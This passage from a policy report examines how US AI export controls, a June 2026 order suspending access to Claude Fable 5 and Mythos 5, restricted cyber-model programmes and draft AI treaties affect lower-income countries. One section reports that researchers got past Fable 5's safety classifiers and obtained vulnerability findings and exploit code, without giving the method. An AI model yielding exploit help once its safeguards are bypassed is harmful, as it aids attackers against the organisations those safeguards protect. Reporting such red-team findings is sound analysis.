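On 15 November 2026 some of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration, the pact mentioned at the start of this report. The State Department's release, which Targeted News Service carried, lists nine partners besides the United States: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Early news reports counted eight because they relied on a Financial Times list that left out Singapore, as the summary on RYT9 shows.

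According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration covers sensitive technology, including goods, software and know-how, as well as infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories promised to enforce their national rules on sensitive technology more strongly, and proposed five working groups on subjects that include supply-chain security and AI adoption. They set no caps on chips. Whether the pact restricts countries outside it depends on how each signatory uses its own export law.

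India is the only lower-income country among the ten. The diffusion rule would have put it and four other partners, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, in the capped middle group. These five have capital, engineers, ports or a large market to offer. Malawi has much less to bargain with, and the declaration gives it no way to join. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the group an "exclusive small circle". The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own reasons to object, but the description fits the membership fairly well.

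Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The fund is not meant to buy chips for poorer countries, and even the full sum would buy only about 8,300 at $30,000 each.

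Joining also has drawbacks. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A country's people can supply the land and electricity for data centres while the country gets little say over who uses them.

### Evidence of real effects

Nobody can measure the effects of the country caps, because the government withdrew them two days before anyone had to comply. Some companies may have changed their plans between January and May 2025, but data centres take a year or more to build, so four months was little time for any effect to show. The forecasts that chip makers and the rule's supporters made about its effects were therefore never tested.

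The licence requirements of October 2023 did take effect, so they could be used to compare countries that needed a licence, such as Vietnam and Pakistan, with countries that did not, such as Indonesia and Bangladesh. But Vietnam and Pakistan differ from the others in many ways that affect demand for chips, from the electricity supply to the size of the software industry. A fair test would need each country's number of applications, refusals and months of delay, along with the orders that buyers never placed because they expected a refusal.

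The figures on compute by country are too coarse to fill this gap. The share of AI supercomputing outside the United States and China was about 10% both before the controls and in early 2025, which makes a dramatic loss for third countries as a group unlikely. But a serious loss in one small country would not show up in that figure.

Uncertainty about the rules may itself have hurt local companies more than large American ones. Between October 2023 and May 2025, a company that wanted to build a data center in Malaysia faced one rule that did not restrict it, then another that would have capped its chips, and then the withdrawal of that second rule with a promise of a replacement. A large American cloud company can move its chips to another country if the rules change. A Malaysian or Kenyan company has only one home market, and its bank will charge more for a loan if a decision in Washington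 could leave the data center empty.

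## Cutting off access to advanced models: the June 2026 order

In June 2026, the United States cut off foreign access to two of the most capable AI models in the world. The cutoff showed that a company that depends on someone else's model over the internet may get no warning before losing access. Companies that rent out chips, by comparison, usually have months to prepare for a new export rule.

### From the order to its reversal

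On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that seem to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for finding and repairing software flaws.

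At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

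The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says that Amazon shared its findings with the administration and that the White House became concerned about China's access. RANE describes the method as a route into Mythos 5, but Anthropic says it worked on Fable 5 and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

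Anthropic complied but objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a commercial model. Every model it later tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, a foreign attacker could have got the same help from Kimi, a Chinese model, and the order protected very little.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government acted before the tests were finished. If the method had unlocked everything Mythos can do, waiting two weeks for a careful review could have been a serious mistake. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists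 every attempt to bypass its safeguards.

The government never published the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is a 2018 law on export controls. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such "is-informed" letters to stop particular sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

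Just Security also mentions speculation that the government singled Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of its models. If that dispute contributed to the order, it is part of the reason programmers in Nairobi lost a tool.

The government reversed the order in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back for users around the world on 1 July.

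*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions that Lutnick's letter attached to the reversal. Anthropic must look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises.

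Anthropic also offered the government early access to future models that surpass the best existing ones in areas relevant to national security. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. None of the reported terms gives foreign customers or their governments a say in a future suspension.

In the same weeks, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, without an export order. OpenAI said it would first preview the model to government-approved partners and release it more widely in the following weeks. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary framework in which developers offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted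 partners get them. For a customer in Dhaka, such a request has much the same effect as an export control, with even less in writing to challenge.

### What users abroad lost

The direct loss was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a product that depended on it. Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model, or use a competitor's model.

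Suppose, as a made-up example, that programmers at a software company in Bengaluru are 10% more productive with Fable 5 than with the next best model they can get. The models were unavailable for about 18 days, or 5% of a year, so the company lost about 0.5% of a year's output. If the order had been permanent and no better model had become available, the company would have lost 10% of its output each year.

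Neither figure covers the loss of an older model that organisations had already built into their work. The June order did not cut off access to those models, so it provides little evidence of how much damage a broader order would do.

### The response in India and Africa

The political reaction was much larger than the direct loss, especially in India, Anthropic's second-largest market. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two days Indians were debating a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year for the country's own AI. Others called for more use of open-source and Chinese models.

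The government also responded by starting to plan AI infrastructure under domestic control, to reduce the effect of any future restrictions, according to a report in The Economic Times cited in Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. It asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. Each year, the proposed fund would spend nearly five times the ₹103.7 billion allocated to the existing IndiaAI Mission.

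Domestic data centres would solve only part of the problem. The June order applied to people by nationality, so an Indian bank would have lost access to Fable 5 even if Anthropic had run the model in a data centre in Mumbai. To keep using AI under such an order, the bank would need an open-weight or Indian model and the chips to run it.

In a commentary that appeared in Senegal the morning after the shutdown, *Fable 5 et Mythos 5*, Mohamet (2026) argued that some AI systems have become so strategic that access to them can depend on nationality, and called this a signal that Africa can no longer ignore. Some European lawmakers made a similar complaint, describing Washington's power as a "kill switch" and saying the European Union needed to secure its own AI. Germany and France can do far more about this than Senegal, because they have the money to build alternatives.

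There is no good measurement of whether the order caused a shift to open-weight or Chinese models. The calls in India were proposals, and Chinese models were already gaining users for other reasons, mainly price. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July would also have attracted developers without the order. To separate these causes, researchers would need usage data by country for the weeks before and after 12 June. The data would need to cover downloaded models, which people worried about being cut off would be most likely to choose.

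### Models for selected partners only

Anthropic was already restricting access to its strongest cyber model two months before the government's order. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April but decided not to release it to the public, because attackers as well as defenders could use it to find vulnerabilities. Instead, it gave roughly 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them.

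Most of the early participants were based in the United States, and no Indian company was thought to be among them, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, confirmed that officials were talking to the US administration and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that the companies that run much of the country's digital payments also asked for access, including Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's parent, One97.

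On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British banks would get the model within days. If Anthropic kept to that plan, they got it nearly six weeks before the first Indian organisations.

While they waited, Indian companies used the models they could buy. The Paypers' *India tests banking and ID systems against Mythos AI threat* reports that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for flaws in their software. The Infosys software included Finacle, which many financial institutions use. A repair to Finacle also protects banks in other countries that install the repair. CERT-In, the state cybersecurity agency, tested systems that included Aadhaar, the national identity programme.

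On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. All of them first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic did not publish the list, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) names fourteen countries, citing the Financial Times. India is the only lower-income country among them. The others are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight countries in Western Europe.

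India got few of the places. Sources told Asia Insurance Post that it had fewer than ten participants, drawn from both government and the private sector. Even nine would be only about 6% of the new organisations, while India has more than a sixth of the world's people.

A place on the list also didn't guarantee quick access. For *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos*, Capital Brief contacted nearly 40 Australian companies and government agencies just after the announcement, and none would confirm they had the model. Australia is rich and a close American ally, so some of the delay had nothing to do with income.

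No African country is among the fourteen. TechCentral reported in April that the South African bank Capitec wanted early access, and that the country's big banks were rushing to work out what Mythos meant for their defences. In May MyBroadband reported that most South African firms were still outside the programme, and quoted the head of a security company who thought this could widen the gap between firms that can test their systems against AI attacks and those that can't. The point is sound, although people who sell security products have a reason to stress such dangers.

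The June order set India back again. Anthropic says that the US government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but that the company was still coordinating with it on wider access to Mythos 5 for partners, including those abroad. American officials therefore still influenced who got access after the formal controls ended. In July, Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) described Mythos 5 as available only to the original Glasswing participants. No Indian company seems to have been in that group, so the Indian organisations that joined in June would have had to wait for the newer model.

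S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, said that India was testing critical code with other models that were "around 60-70% as capable" as Mythos. This is a rough estimate, and it's unclear what it measures. If it means that these models find 65 of every 100 flaws that Mythos would find, they would miss 35, and an attacker with a better tool may need only one of those.

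### Who should get a head start

The case for restricting these models is strong. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day. A bank in Accra would have had the model too, but criminals would probably have exploited its flaws before it could patch them. Finding flaws is now the easier step. Anthropic says the bottleneck is checking, disclosing and patching them, which takes skilled engineers.

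The way Anthropic chooses its partners also puts smaller countries at a disadvantage. It estimates that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners on this basis is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible when places are limited. But Ghana has only about 35 million people, so even an attack on its whole payment system would affect far fewer than 100 million.

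The danger to organisations outside the programme grows as the head start ends. While only trusted partners have a model, most attackers don't have it either. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By December 2026, the early end of that range, an American bank that joined in April would have had eight months to find and fix its weak points, and an Indian organisation that joined in June would have had six. A bank in Lagos or Accra that never got in would have had to rely on weaker models and other people's patches.

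Cyberattacks in Ghana have since shown what is at stake. At the end of November, the Bank of Ghana temporarily restricted mobile money and bank transactions after attacks on several sectors of the economy, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) reports that the central bank identified the threat as an "agent swarm", a term that usually means many AI agents working together. It isn't clear that access to Mythos would have prevented the attacks, but getting better defences after everyone else is a serious risk for a country where people pay for food and bus fares by phone.

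Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 had access in June, or 0.1% if 200,000 need them. The company plans to include more countries and to give many more organisations access for specific defensive tasks. The harm to lower-income countries from the restriction depends mostly on whether they get access under those plans before attackers get similar models.

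### What the episode adds to the argument

The order is good evidence that the United States can end foreign access to a model within hours, without publishing a reason. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little notice. Those developers' foreign customers face the same risk, and they can't vote in congressional elections.

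The order is poor evidence for premise 3, that controls fall harder on latecomers. It treated a German, a Japanese and a Kenyan alike, and Americans lost access as well. American organisations got Mythos 5 back before everyone else, in rich and poor countries alike. The order lasted less than three weeks, so it can't have done much to widen the gap in AI use. A single government also made the decision, so it doesn't show how a treaty written by many countries would work.

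Glasswing is better evidence that controls lock lower-income countries out. Nearly all the countries known to be in the programme are rich, and the extra months they had to prepare could matter if attacks become more common. But in the countries left out, only cyber defenders lost anything, because teachers, doctors and shopkeepers there could use Fable 5 from July, like everyone else.

A second order might be harder on foreign users than the first. In June the government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off American customers, which gave it a good reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to determine users' nationality. If companies build such checks, the government could cut off foreign users without cutting off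 Americans, and it would face much less pressure at home to reverse the order.

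## What proposed international agreements would do to latecomers

Unlike the chip rules and the June order, which one government imposed alone, a treaty would involve many governments, and people disagree about whom it would favour. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that slowing AI could turn into gatekeeping. American opponents of treaties worry instead that other countries would gain. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that if the United States accepted limits on its AI industry, other nations would use them "to either catch up or potentially even race ahead". They mean countries like China and Russia, which they expect to ignore any agreement, but limits on American companies would also give a latecomer that complied, such as India, time to close the gap.

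Both sides could be right, because they have different agreements in mind. Proposals use four kinds of rule, and the earlier model of catching up helps to compare them.

| Rule | Who may train stronger models | Gap in building AI | Gap in using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry ban | Only states that already lead | Grows, because latecomers stand still while leaders advance | Depends on whether leaders sell access |
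| Common ceiling | Anyone, up to the same limit | Shrinks for countries that can afford to train | Shrinks if good models get cheaper and spread |
| Freeze | Nobody | Stays as it is | Can shrink, because people can still adopt existing models |
| Monopoly | One joint project | Disappears among members, grows for everyone else | Depends on the project's terms |

Most lower-income countries train no AI models close to the frontier, so the last column matters most to them. Draft agreements usually combine several of these rules, and a single exemption or voting rule can change who gains.

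### Entry bans and open release

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares ways of governing powerful technologies with military uses. It finds that only one multilateral option, non-proliferation combined with norms of use, has a strong historical precedent. Under this option, states that have the technology keep it and accept norms on its use, while the others agree not to acquire it.

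Norms of use could make latecomers safer, for instance if the leaders promised not to attack other countries' payment systems with AI, but they wouldn't help latecomers build AI. The clause that would do the most harm to most people in poorer countries would probably be a limit on open release. A government can guard uranium, but a developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to every country at once. A treaty against the spread of advanced AI would therefore have to forbid developers to publish models above some level. The American diffusion rule of 2025 exempted open-weight models, but a non-proliferation treaty with that exemption would leave open a major way for advanced AI to spread.

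A treaty clause banning the release of better open-weight models would do more harm if it were permanent, because people who rely on open-weight models would fall further behind every year. A treaty could instead let developers publish a model once closed models of the same ability had been on sale for a year. The lag would then settle at about 12 months, which is tolerable for a tutoring programme in Benin City, and defenders would have a year to repair the flaws that the new models could find.

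Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that pattern holds for AI, the leading states will be more willing to keep others out than to stop themselves, and the easiest agreement to reach will be the worst one for latecomers. But Emery-Xu and colleagues think that non-proliferation may work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, and that it is too soon to tell which kind of regime is most feasible.

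### Chips in exchange for inspection

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for frontier AI and monitor whether states meet them. Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Latecomers could buy these chips in large quantities once the agency found them compliant.

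This is a conditional entry ban. The agreement would sort countries by how they regulate AI, whereas the diffusion rule sorted them mainly by their security ties to the United States. In principle, Kenya could qualify even if a rich Gulf state did not. The standards would apply to training runs above about 10²⁶ operations, and Belfield wants that threshold to rise over time, so only the largest companies would have to meet them. The threshold is good for latecomers because a small developer in Lagos would face no paperwork.

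The burden on governments is less fair. A country would need a law on frontier AI and officials able to enforce it before it could import a large quantity of chips, even if nobody there planned to train a frontier model. How much this matters depends on what counts as a large quantity. If the agreement allowed every buyer 1,700 chips a year without certification, as the diffusion rule did for most countries, the requirement would hardly affect Malawi or Nepal.

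Belfield also describes features that manufacturers could build into the chips, including a limit on how fast chips can exchange data. This would stop an owner from connecting thousands of them for a large training run. Members could sell such chips to countries that could not buy normal ones. A hospital there could still run a model on them, so the clause would be generous to most poor countries, but it would keep India out of frontier training.

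Another feature is riskier for users. Each chip would need a digital certificate that an outside authority keeps renewing, and without it the chip would slow down or stop. A foreign authority could then switch off the system of a bank in Accra even if the bank had bought its own chips and downloaded an open-weight model, which would otherwise seem to protect it from a repeat of the June order.

The agreement needs the active support of only five chip-producing economies, all of them high-income: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects China would probably stay outside. He concedes that critics may see an unfair divide between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He replies that American chip controls already affect the whole world and will probably continue, so an agreement would at least offer excluded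 states a way to regain access.

The reply is strongest for a country that can't buy chips now. India can buy them without an American licence, so the agreement would add a condition it doesn't face today.

### One project for everyone, or for allies

Emery-Xu and colleagues' last option is an international monopoly, in which a single body would control the technology. Many scholars and policymakers wanted this for nuclear technology in the 1940s. An AI monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a limit on every country's AI, but states might lose some sovereignty.

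If only a joint international project could build frontier AI, Malawi would give up much less than the United States, because it can't afford to build frontier AI anyway. If every state had a vote and the project had to serve all of them, this could be the best design for the poorest countries. But they would have no other supplier if the project raised its prices or neglected their languages.

Belfield proposes a narrower version, a joint project between the United States, its allies and Western AI companies. He names the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as possible partners, but no lower-income countries. The project would pool the cost of frontier training, which he thinks could require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Other Western projects would eventually merge into it.

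Belfield's main comparison is with the F-35 fighter jet program, which has three tiers of partner countries, reflecting how much each paid and the order in which it gets access. If an AI project copied this, Indonesia might buy a place in the lowest tier, but the Congo could not. He counts sharing access and benefits with allies as a drawback for the United States, so countries outside the alliance have little reason to expect generous treatment unless the founding agreement requires it.

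Belfield reasonably argues that this project would be more legitimate than one run by a company or a single government, because several democracies would be responsible for it. But he doesn't compare it with a project open to all countries, and voters in India or Nigeria could not remove any of the governments in charge.

### A halt under American and Chinese control

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping AI from becoming generally more capable until it is safe to continue, which they say could take decades.

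The draft limits the number of operations used in training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The costs in the table are based on those times and a rental price of $3 per chip per hour.

| Size of training run | Rule | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to about $8,400 |
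| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | $8,400 to $840,000 |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | – |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned | – |

This ceiling applies to every country and is very low. Even a low-income country's government could pay for the largest permitted training run, though it would also need engineers and data. The middle band is more of a problem for a country that wants to develop its own AI. For a run in that band, an Indian laboratory would have to give officials of the treaty's technical body access to all its training code and data, and a Chinese inspector could veto the run.

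However, the ceiling is lower than the compute used to train models the leaders already have. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the draft lets people go on using them. A latecomer could not train a comparable model from scratch without more efficient methods. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would require methods 100 times as efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year, which would make this possible in a little over four years. But the draft also bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, and the technical body can lower the ceiling if methods improve anyway. The draft would therefore prevent the leaders from extending their lead in building AI and prevent anyone else from closing it.

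Treaties have sometimes made leading countries give things up. As Scher and colleagues point out, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. It also fixed their ranking by allowing Japan only three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States. The draft AI agreement would not require leading countries to destroy their existing chips. Its drafters considered this, but decided that monitoring the chips would be enough and would preserve their benefits.

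The halt would be much easier on people who only use AI. An advice service for Kenyan farmers could keep its open-weight model, which would stop falling further behind closed models because they would have stopped improving too. Most adaptation to local languages could also continue. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the Sunflower team could train its 32-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens before it needed approval. That is almost certainly far more text than exists in all of Uganda's languages.

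The draft would also help latecomers by exempting some narrow uses. It encourages research on applications such as drug discovery, and allows larger training runs for medical technology and other uses that the technical body considers safe. A laboratory in Nairobi could ask to train a large model for malaria drugs, although the United States or China could veto the exemption.

The larger loss would be the tools that did not yet exist when the halt began, perhaps including one that could do a shopkeeper's accounts unaided. Negotiators might also drop the permission to keep using existing models. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models could do little to advance superintelligence, but they warned that once a model could do a large part of AI research, an agreement would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones. Models have since come much closer to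 that point. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore restrict access to the best existing models, which would affect far more people in lower-income countries than a ban on training would.

### Chips, inspections and votes under the halt

The draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to arrange this and would then have to update the register every 90 days. The threshold is low enough to cover a university's computer room. If a government had to move the chips to a larger site, the university could still use them remotely, but only when its internet connection was working.

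Some of the poorest countries might get chips more easily than they do now. The technical body would normally approve sales between members, with no national quota. If the treaty replaced American licensing rules, the university in Kinshasa could expect approval for its eight-chip server, which would be too small to need monitoring.

Making chips would be harder. Members could transfer chip-making equipment only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously, and at first the council would consist of the United States and China. India, which is trying to build a chip industry, would need the consent of China, its rival, to get equipment from members. The draft also bans research into better AI chips and ways of making them, which would protect the companies that already make the best ones.

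The council could limit world chip production to a level that lets members replace old chips and expand modestly. Suppose the United States and China have 90% of the world's AI computing power, which was their share among the largest clusters in 2025, and the total grows by 5% a year. If each country gets new chips in proportion to what it already has, the other countries' share stays at 10% for as long as the limit lasts. If all the growth goes to the other countries, their share reaches 22% after three years. A clause giving latecomers the first claim on new chips would help them a great deal, but the draft leaves that decision to the council.

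The inspection rules also favour the two powers. A surprise inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, while India could not. Foreign inspectors might also have less access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may see this as unfair.

Other members could attend a review conference every three years and could propose amendments, but the council could ignore their proposals. An amendment would take effect once the council agreed on it, even if every other member objected. The draft also sets no end date for the halt, which would last until the dangers had passed. Both powers would have to agree to lift the limits, so India could wait for decades under rules it had no vote on.

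Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic. No halt can work without the United States and China, and a small council can act quickly. The two vetoes would also stop either power from relaxing the limits to suit its own companies. Under the draft, the council's members would pay the regular budget, so poorer countries would not have to fund the inspections.

A country like Bangladesh would have little real choice about joining, because refusing would leave it much worse off. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to a country outside the agreement, and they would need authorisation to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Those chips include the main processors in nearly all new phones and laptops. At first the country could still rent computing power and use AI services from abroad, but the proposal suggests that members could cut those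 off too. Members could then impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack data centres they believed were being used to build superintelligence.

### Slowing the frontier

A slowdown like the one Amodei called for in 2026 is milder than a halt, but its effect on latecomers depends on whether they must also slow down. In the earlier model, halving only the leader's speed also halved the gap in capability. If the same limit of half a unit a month applied to everyone, the gap would stay at 6 units, and the follower would be twelve months behind instead of six.

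A rule that limits how fast training runs grow could hold latecomers back or let them catch up, depending on how it measures speed. Suppose a rule lets each company double the size of its largest training run every six months. A latecomer whose largest run used 10²⁴ operations would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, even if it had the money to do so at once. A rule that let anyone train up to a common limit, which doubled every six months, would slow only the companies at the frontier. Both rules would slow the leaders equally, so wanting to pace the frontier for safety is no reason to choose the one that holds latecomers back.

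### What governments have agreed so far

Actual diplomacy is far from any of these designs. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the American text calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which commit them only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

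Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The talks included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

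After the summit, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This norm covers how AI is used and leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. A less certain account, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. If that account is right, the only new restriction on anyone's access to AI came from the United States acting alone.

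On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union are members, so some lower-income countries would take part. None of these four subjects limits how capable a model may be, so the compact would not stop the leaders in AI or keep others out.

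The United States is unlikely to accept a global body with power over its companies. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. A universal ceiling on AI or a global monopoly over it is therefore improbable for now. The remaining options are national controls, agreements among small groups of countries, and talks between the United States and China.

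Countries outside those talks can benefit from them, since a warning that prevents an accident protects everyone. But the incident channel is bilateral. If an American or Chinese model turned out to be behind the November cyberattacks in Ghana, the US and Chinese governments could use the channel to warn each other, and neither would have to tell Ghana's.

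## Precedents: nuclear technology, ozone and medicines

No AI treaty exists yet, so the closest evidence on how latecomers would fare under one comes from older agreements on other technologies. Poorer countries accepted restrictions on nuclear technology, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and on copying medicines. Each time, richer countries promised something in return, but how much they delivered varied widely.

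### Nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members had to give up nuclear weapons and open their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. An entry ban on frontier AI could use a cut-off date in the same way.

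In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Neither article sets a sum, a deadline or a penalty. Latecomers can't add these terms by themselves, because any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment. Members also gave up some leverage in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely instead of for another fixed period.

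The most specific promise is in Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and reach gas deposits, and the treaty entitled members without nuclear weapons to this service at the lowest possible price, with no charge for research and development. Nobody ever supplied it, because the idea proved dangerous and uneconomic. AI negotiators could make a similar mistake by promising poorer countries access to a particular model, which would be out of date within a year or two.

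The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut theirs as the Cold War ended. But all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after it took effect.

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how exporting countries responded by drawing up a list of items they would sell only under inspection and forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines are voluntary, but its members write them into their own export laws. Buyers had no vote on the guidelines, but an exporter could use them to refuse a sale even to a country that had joined the treaty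 for the sake of Article IV.

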